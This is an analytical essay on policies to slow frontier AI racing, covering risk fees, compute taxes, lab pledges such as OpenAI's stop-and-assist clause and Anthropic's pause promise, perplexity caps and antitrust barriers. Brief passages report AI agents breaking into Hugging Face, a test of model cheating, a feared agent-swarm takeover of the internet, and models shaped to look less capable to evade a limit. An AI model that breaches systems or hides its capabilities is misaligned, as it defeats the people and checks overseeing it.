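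For AI, then, having some policy strict enough to prevent a catastrophe probably matters much more than whether it is a tax or a limit. But limits have a practical advantage, because compliance can be easier to check. Weitzman notes that it may be impossible to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check that the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, it is easier to check that a developer ran a required test than to measure the remaining risk.

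### Fees, compute prices and profit taxes

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for pricing catastrophic AI risk. Trout presents the plan as compulsory government insurance but says it could also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of current algorithms, so it would keep up with technical progress.

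1. A government agency estimates how much damage various disasters would do.
2. It surveys experts regularly, perhaps every year, on how likely each disaster is for training runs of different sizes. Developers must take part.
3. It uses the answers to set the fees until the next survey.
4. Each developer pays for its training runs at those rates.

A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum pays experts more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly can then expect to earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would therefore ensure that most respondents were independent, and might ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that understating the risk would lower only its rivals' fees.

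The scoring method rewards honest answers, but honest experts can still be wrong. The fee also depends heavily on how the agency combines their answers. If nine experts put the risk of a $100 trillion disaster at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 1%, the median gives a fee of $10 billion and the average gives $109 billion.

Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government insurance. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators had no reason to take more care once the plant was built. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. To reward a developer's precautions, the fee would also have to reflect the experts' judgement of how risky that developer was.

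He would spend some of the money on safety research through a matching formula called Quadratic Financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers give $4 million each, the project gets (5 × 2)² = $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. A project with a single $20 million contribution gets no public money. The formula favours research that many developers want, but a company could exploit it by posing as several contributors.

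A simpler idea is to make computing power more expensive for everyone. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that this can backfire, because safety work needs computing power too. In their model, developers divide it between performance and safety, and a more capable system may be harder to make safe. When developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if

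θ > α/β.

Here α measures how much safety improves with the computing power used for it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and a tax makes it halve the computing power it uses for each. The chance rises to 85% if θ is 2 but falls to 77% if θ is 0.5. A tax could exempt safety work, but that would encourage safety-washing, in which developers label other work as safety work.

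Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies that make computing power cheaper for one developer. In their model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can be careful without falling behind. This assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning. A small subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can increase the danger, because the rival takes less care in order to keep up. These results come from solving the model by computer for many sets of values and are not general proofs. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research could study discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety, which seems a better use of public money than subsidising one chosen developer.

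For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen instead suggest taxing unusually high profits. Officials would not have to define a dangerous training run. But a reckless developer would pay the same as a careful one with equal profits, so the tax would raise money without discouraging any particular risk. The money would still be useful, since the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, received at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Taxes are also easier to pass in the United States than most other laws, because Congress can approve major tax bills by a simple majority.

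Faivre and Cen worry that a company might treat a tax as a "moral license" to carry on. Fines can have this effect. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. This effect is less of an economic problem if the tax covers all the harm. But suppose officials charge $10 billion for a risk they put at 0.01%, and the true figure is 1%. A developer with $20 billion to gain pays the tax, releases its model and says that it has covered the cost to society, while the public faces $1 trillion of expected harm. This is a good reason to combine any tax with safety rules that a company must follow even if it pays.

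### What happened to carbon prices

After decades of argument for pricing carbon, most emissions still have no direct price. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 policies cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average of nearly $21 a ton. But coverage has grown a lot since 2010, when only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions had a price (Our World in Data, *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*).

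Europe and Central Asia raise more than 85% of global carbon pricing revenue, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. More than 70% of the global total comes from emissions trading, in which governments typically limit emissions and let companies buy and sell permits. Even for carbon, where Weitzman's rule favours a tax, governments have raised most of this revenue through limits. Carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada abolished its federal fuel charge.

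An AI tax would avoid some of these difficulties. Drivers would not notice it when they filled up their cars, and most of the notable AI models come from two countries, the United States and China. But while a carbon price that covers 29% of emissions still does some good, because every ton avoided reduces warming, a tax on only some frontier developers might achieve very little if an untaxed one could cause the catastrophe. It might also push training into countries without the tax.

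A country might also choose a policy that is wrong for the rest of the world. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when pollution crosses borders, each country does best to apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits. If a country with 4% of the world's people ignored harm to foreigners, its benefit curve might be only 4% as steep as the world's. It could then sensibly choose a tax when the world as a whole needed a limit.

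Nordhaus blames free riding for the failure of climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 lost members as cutting emissions became expensive, and "there were no penalties for dropping out", he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). The Paris accord of 2015 also relied on voluntary arrangements and so had the same weakness, according to Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020).

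Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a club of countries that cut emissions and put tariffs on goods from countries that don't. He finds that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions do very little, but that small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country $10 billion a year and brings it $2 billion of benefits. It does better to stay out unless the club's tariffs would cost it more than $8 billion.

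An AI club could similarly refuse to sell chips to countries that did not tax or limit their developers. But its penalties would have to outweigh what a government hoped to gain by staying out. A government that expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power would value that gain at far more than $8 billion a year. It might also accept heavy tariffs if it thought its developers needed only another year or two to win.

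## Do company pledges not to race hold?

A developer can also promise to hold back without waiting for a tax or a court. Such promises are easy to keep while rivals are far behind, so the useful evidence comes from how companies treated them once the race became close.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made the boldest of these promises in its 2018 Charter. It worried that late work on AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People call this the stop-and-assist or merge-and-assist clause.

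The clause leaves most of its terms undefined. A value-aligned project presumably wants AGI to benefit everyone, but the Charter contains no test for that. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, as Desmarais recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Each company could conclude from this that the other had the wrong values.

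Deciding who is safety-conscious is no easier. In Gray Swan's test of cheating, OpenAI's best model did better than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Directors who didn't want to stop could cite the test, and a rival could cite the break-in.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its example of a rival being "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That could mean the rival's chance of building AGI at all, or its chance of building AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have an independent 60% chance of building AGI within two years, on the same schedule. The rival meets the condition on the first reading. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 84%, and the rival comes first in only half of those cases, so its chance of beating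 OpenAI is 42% and it doesn't meet the condition on the second reading. If the rival had made the same promise, the first reading would require each company to stop competing and help the other.

The Charter doesn't say who decides when OpenAI must stop racing, so in practice OpenAI decides. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which requires the company to race hard until then.

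### Why a rival would have to believe it

In the 2013 racing model, such a promise could lower the risk of disaster. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.5, the runner-up 1.2 and the third team 0.9, all capabilities are public, and enmity is 1. The leader can set its safety level equal to its lead, 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the runner-up stops, the leader is 0.6 ahead of the next team and the risk falls to 40%. If the runner-up also helps the leader, raising the leader's capability by 0.2, the risk falls to 20%. The promise also gives the leader a reason to be careful, because only a safety-conscious leader gets the help.

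But the leader must choose its safety level before it knows whether the runner-up will keep its word. If it chooses 0.6 and the runner-up keeps racing, the runner-up can win with a safety level just below 0.3, and the leader gets nothing. Let *b* be the probability the leader assigns to the runner-up keeping its promise. Choosing 0.6 is worth 0.6*b* on average, while staying at 0.3 is worth 0.3 for certain. The leader therefore takes more care only if *b* is above one half. Below that, the promise has no effect on the leader's choice, even if the runner-up intends to keep it. A company will find it hard to inspire that much confidence if stopping would lose it hundreds of billions of dollars and no rival can sue it for carrying on.

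The benefit also depends on the third team's capability. If it is 1.15 instead of 0.9, the runner-up's exit lowers the risk only from 70% to 65%. Similarly, in Gan's model, restraint by one of three firms brought only 27% of the benefit of a common rule. The clause also does not apply when the leader is reckless, which is when the danger is greatest.

### What became of the clause

For several years the promise had some contractual force. The operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would end its nonprofit's control of the business, and the proposal did not mention the Charter.

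The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, included the Charter in their conditions for letting a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment by the new for-profit company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed promise to stop and assist. It added that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry the promise out.

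The California agreement requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control, mission or headquarters, but it does not list changes to the Charter. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might include changes to the Charter. A San Francisco court hears disputes under the California agreement, but the only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival that had relied on the promise could not enforce the agreement itself.

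The nonprofit's directors are the natural judges of whether the clause applies, and they have reasons to decide that it doesn't. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the restructuring, nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the company stopped competing, much of that value could be lost. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. But neither attorney general's announcement or agreement explicitly gives the committee power to send OpenAI's engineers to help a competitor.

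By March 2026 some people were arguing that the clause already applied. They are right only if a careful, well-meaning rival is ahead of OpenAI, or at least level with it, and is more likely than not to build AGI by early 2028. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, and Desmarais reports that in April it was valued at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI. But valuations don't measure closeness to AGI, and being level isn't being ahead. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can settle it while OpenAI leaves the terms undefined.

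On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais noticed that the promise to stop and assist is not among them. Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a real pause, but he names no trigger for one, and OpenAI could return to the race afterwards. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not mention the missing promise.

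The Charter was still online in mid-August 2026 and still contained the clause. Altman's list did not formally repeal the clause, and the agreement with California can end only if both sides consent in writing. But in June OpenAI (2026) named Altman's five principles, not the Charter's, as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI has therefore not formally withdrawn the promise, but there is little sign that it plans to carry it out.

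OpenAI's leaders now also have an argument against the Charter's clause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If every careful company joined the leader, fewer rivals would remain to check what the winner did. This is a serious objection, although the Charter already warned against concentrating power in 2018. The same post calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a restraint that would leave several companies competing.

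OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a separate AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Unlike the Charter, the clause involved a wealthy partner with a reason to enforce the terms. In October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would check any announcement of AGI. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. A contract protects the people who signed it, who can agree to change it without asking anyone else.

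### Pledging the winnings

The most general promise is older than the Charter. In January 2017, AI researchers meeting at Asilomar drew up 23 principles, including one that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among the signatories. The principle has no trigger, judge or penalty, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

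A windfall clause is a far more specific pledge, in which a firm promises to give away much of any enormous profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 mainly to spread the benefits of AI, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that it could also slow a race. The paper adds two quantities to the 2013 model. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written here as *d*, measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the prize donated, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

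If the AI is safe, the winner now gets 1 − τ*d* instead of 1, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to *e*(1 − τ). The firms therefore behave as if their enmity were

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in a race with *e* = 1, and both firms value a donated prize at 60% of one they keep, so *d* = 0.4.

| Share pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff |
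|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising away 80% of the prize, because without the pledges it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster and getting nothing. A suitable pledge would make this leader better off for any *d* below about 0.77. If its initial safety level were 0.9, the limit would be about 0.53. Firms can therefore gain the most from a windfall clause when the race is most dangerous.

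No firm wants to give up profits alone, so the clause would take effect only after every competitor had signed. The paper also finds that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, and concludes that an early pledge is credible. But this finding doesn't cover the period after the race, when a winner with a safe AI gets 1 by keeping everything and 0.68 by paying. Only a court or some other outside power can make the winner pay, and the paper acknowledges that a winner might be strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect during the race that the winner won't pay, the pledge won't make them more careful.

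OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped its investors' profits and gave its nonprofit a right to everything above the cap. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake instead. Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. In the windfall model, more competitors make the pledge more attractive. The difference is that all the firms in the model sign, while OpenAI had capped profits on its own and was competing for investors with companies that had not.

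### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each capability level required its own protections, and that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic itself judged whether the required protections were in place.

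The promise probably had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic activated stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it regards the pressure to have safeguards ready on time as one of the policy's successes.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version without the promise. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of pressure it expected from rivals.

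Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a long pause in a race against careless rivals, where the models of AI races also predict that one firm's restraint achieves little. It is less convincing for short pauses, since OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and remained a leading developer.

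Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes delay conditional on competitors. An appendix covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying until it can do so.

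In the 2013 model, a self-interested leader uses its lead for safety, much as Anthropic promises to do. Anthropic should therefore find this promise fairly easy to keep, but it may not change much. The commitment to match careful rivals is more demanding, but the evidence it depends on will be hard to get. With four competitors and an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have only a 41% chance of obtaining it about all four. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

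In that situation, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other developers, it must also publish an analysis of the competition and say what it has done to encourage regulation. Outside reviewers may criticise some risk reports in public, but they cannot stop a release.

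Mutual testing could supply some of the missing evidence about rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added provisions about competitors to their safety frameworks a year before Anthropic's change. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other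 developer. If two companies both followed this last rule, they could not push each other's safeguards lower and lower, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But one very careless company could still lower the minimum that the rule sets for everyone else.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had fewer conditions. Google reasoned that some precautions do little for society unless all the relevant developers take them, so whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reasoning fairly describes a weakest-link problem, but a pledge based on it lets each developer wait for the others to act.

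### Which promises lasted

| Pledge | Trigger | Judge | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle | None | None | None | Too vague to test |
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI | Possible action by an attorney general | Kept in 2025, absent from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's profit caps | Profits above the cap | Set by contract | Legal action under the contract | Removed in 2025 |
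| Windfall clause | Enormous profits | Set by contract | Legal action, if a court can enforce it | A proposal |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic | Loss of trust | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's conditional delays | A clear lead, or careful rivals | Anthropic | Loss of trust | In the policy since February 2026 |
| OpenAI's rival clause | A rival's unsafe release | OpenAI | Loss of trust | Permits weaker safeguards under pressure |
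| Google DeepMind's rival clause | Others not taking similar precautions | Google | Loss of trust | Permits weaker safeguards under pressure |

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the best test of what made a promise last, because the company had to deal with several old promises at once. The stop-and-assist clause survived because two attorneys general insisted on the Charter. The profit caps had been part of OpenAI's structure for six years, but they were not among the officials' conditions, and they disappeared. Pressure from an outsider with legal power seems to have mattered more than how firmly OpenAI had worded either promise.

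Promises that require little sacrifice also last longer. Nobody has had to repeal the Asilomar principle, and a company gives nothing up by following a clause that permits weaker safeguards. Anthropic's original promise to pause was clear enough for outsiders to see when it would apply, and potentially very expensive, which gave the company a reason to change it before it applied. How long a pledge lasts is therefore a poor measure of its value, since a precise promise that lasts two years and gets safeguards built on time may do more good than a vague one that lasts for decades.

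Laws can preserve parts of a pledge after the company changes its mind. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California's fines for breaking a published safety plan make it harder to ignore a promise quietly, but the developer can still rewrite the plan. (Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a breach of its scaling policy may not count.)

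Longer notice of changes would make these promises more useful to rivals. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, and it issued four revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. If a company had to announce a year in advance that it was dropping a promise to pause, competitors could rely on the promise for that year, and regulators would have time to respond.

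## Can an agreement slow every developer?

A company that gives a year's notice is still free to drop a promise. A binding agreement could hold all developers to the same limit. In Gan's model, such a common rule reduced the danger far more than restraint by one firm. Several proposals in 2026 were meant to make such an agreement more likely.

### What a joint limit needs

An agreement needs something outsiders can measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three options. Input limits restrict the resources that go into AI development, such as computing power. Safety gates stop development until a model meets a safety standard, and speed limits cap how much progress developers can make in a given period. Input limits are popular because computing power is easy to count, but Leicht thinks developers could easily get around them, for example by recording research as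 work for customers. He would combine all three, and warns that nobody has yet settled how pacing would work.

The agreement also needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, a fine of more than 2 made both companies careful, if cheats always paid it. If inspectors catch only half the cheating, the fine has to be more than 4. If a developer could gain $20 billion by cheating and inspectors would catch it one time in four, the fine has to exceed $80 billion. If they would catch it less than one time in 25, even a fine equal to the company's entire value of $500 billion would not be enough. If inspectors catch the cheating before a release, blocking the release can work better than a fine because it takes away the $20 billion gain.

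Finally, the agreement has to cover newcomers and foreign rivals. Suppose four developers stop at a limit while a fifth, a year behind, keeps going. After a year the fifth has caught up, and each of the four has a reason to start again.

### Statements, essays and an accord

Most of the 2026 proposals that came from the industry or the White House lack several of these parts:

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Penalty | Who is covered |
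|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier statement | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None | Nobody yet |
| White House accord | Nothing about speed | Auditors | None | Six companies |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Anthropic and outside evaluators | Loss of trust | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use for 60 to 90 days, and capability without matching safety | Government or licensed testers, and outside evaluators | Testers could block training or release | Companies at or near the frontier |
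| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability, measured partly by how well a model predicts text | Not named | Not named | Developers that agree |

In their statement of 28 July, the employees asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. A launch-day copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

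The statement doesn't change any developer's payoffs. It could still help in a coordination problem, because each company learns that many people at its rivals would support restraint. But most of those people don't decide when their company trains its next model.

Amodei's September essay went further. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

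1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei said parts of the second would need government support. The commitment therefore helps with detection but does not itself limit anyone's speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can make pacing possible, though both firms may still race if each expects the other to.

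The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It has four layers of control and audit, and Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A company might slow down if an audit found a problem it could not ignore. But a company that hurried anyway would risk only its reputation, so the accord does little to change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Karpf's objection that evaluators need legal backing also applies here.

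### A waiting period for self-improvement

In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

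Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off there will be six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months. The longer total is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain for safety research. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

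A shared waiting period would also be less of a competitive risk for each developer than a voluntary one. Amodei points out that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits 90 days alone might lose its lead, whereas nobody in the group gains on anyone else if they all wait. This is the main reason to prefer his proposed law to Anthropic's pledge.

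The pledge is still evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, since a company that meant to race regardless would be unlikely to give up six weeks of pretraining. The cost to Anthropic's investors may be smaller than it looks. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the effects of a long slowdown.

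The waiting period has two obvious loopholes. A developer could improve its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's version also lets safety and security researchers use the new model immediately. This exemption makes sense, but a developer could abuse it by labeling other work as safety research, so evaluators would have to check what the researchers were actually doing.

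Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep existing liability for negligence, so developers that took reasonable care would still not pay for the remaining risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough. But he considers even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

### Perplexity as the yardstick

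Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would limit AI capability itself. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be.

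They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Suppose a text has *N* words, and just before each word the model gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. (Real models predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) The model's loss on the text is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is eᴸ. If a model gives the right word a probability of 50% in one place and 2% in another, its perplexity over the two is 10, the same as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go *below* a certain figure.

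Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors how far the company has got. In the 2013 racing model, such information could make a race more dangerous, but a joint limit on capability also requires it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's scores and an offer to work together. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That later stage of training, by trial and reward, doesn't count towards a model's perplexity score but can make the model much more capable. Lorica (2026),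 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If frontier developers followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit (range 16 to 34). The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because developers would move money and staff into kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

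A developer can game a limit on perplexity by making a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating, because a company might have legitimate reasons to switch to a training method that happens to worsen the score.

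Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, which is progress that developers have made but not yet used. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and capabilities could jump if somebody stole those methods or the limit ended. A waiting period has a similar problem, because capable models pile up unused. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods, though that would be harder to check than a score.

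They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party ran it. That seems right, because even a partial slowdown would give safety researchers more time. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. The lack of a judge and a penalty is a more basic weakness, because a developer that expected its rivals to break the limit would gain by breaking it first.

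### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

An agreement to slow AI development could work like a cartel, in which competitors agree to sell less or charge more. Suppose four AI companies each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months. If they agree to release one a year instead, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to a faster rival, while customers wait longer for better models. The agreement could be profitable even if AI posed no danger, so the companies' willingness to slow down together is not, by itself, good evidence that they are doing it for safety.

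Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause risks violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause could be treated this way because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

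The companies' legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but no company can count on the others. A formal agreement is more dependable but carries much more legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

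Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that the Sherman Act assumes competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale, which is the externality argument. But few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

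In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed in public to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Parekh reports that several technology executives, including Altman and Elon Musk, had endorsed Amodei's essay within hours.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push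 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

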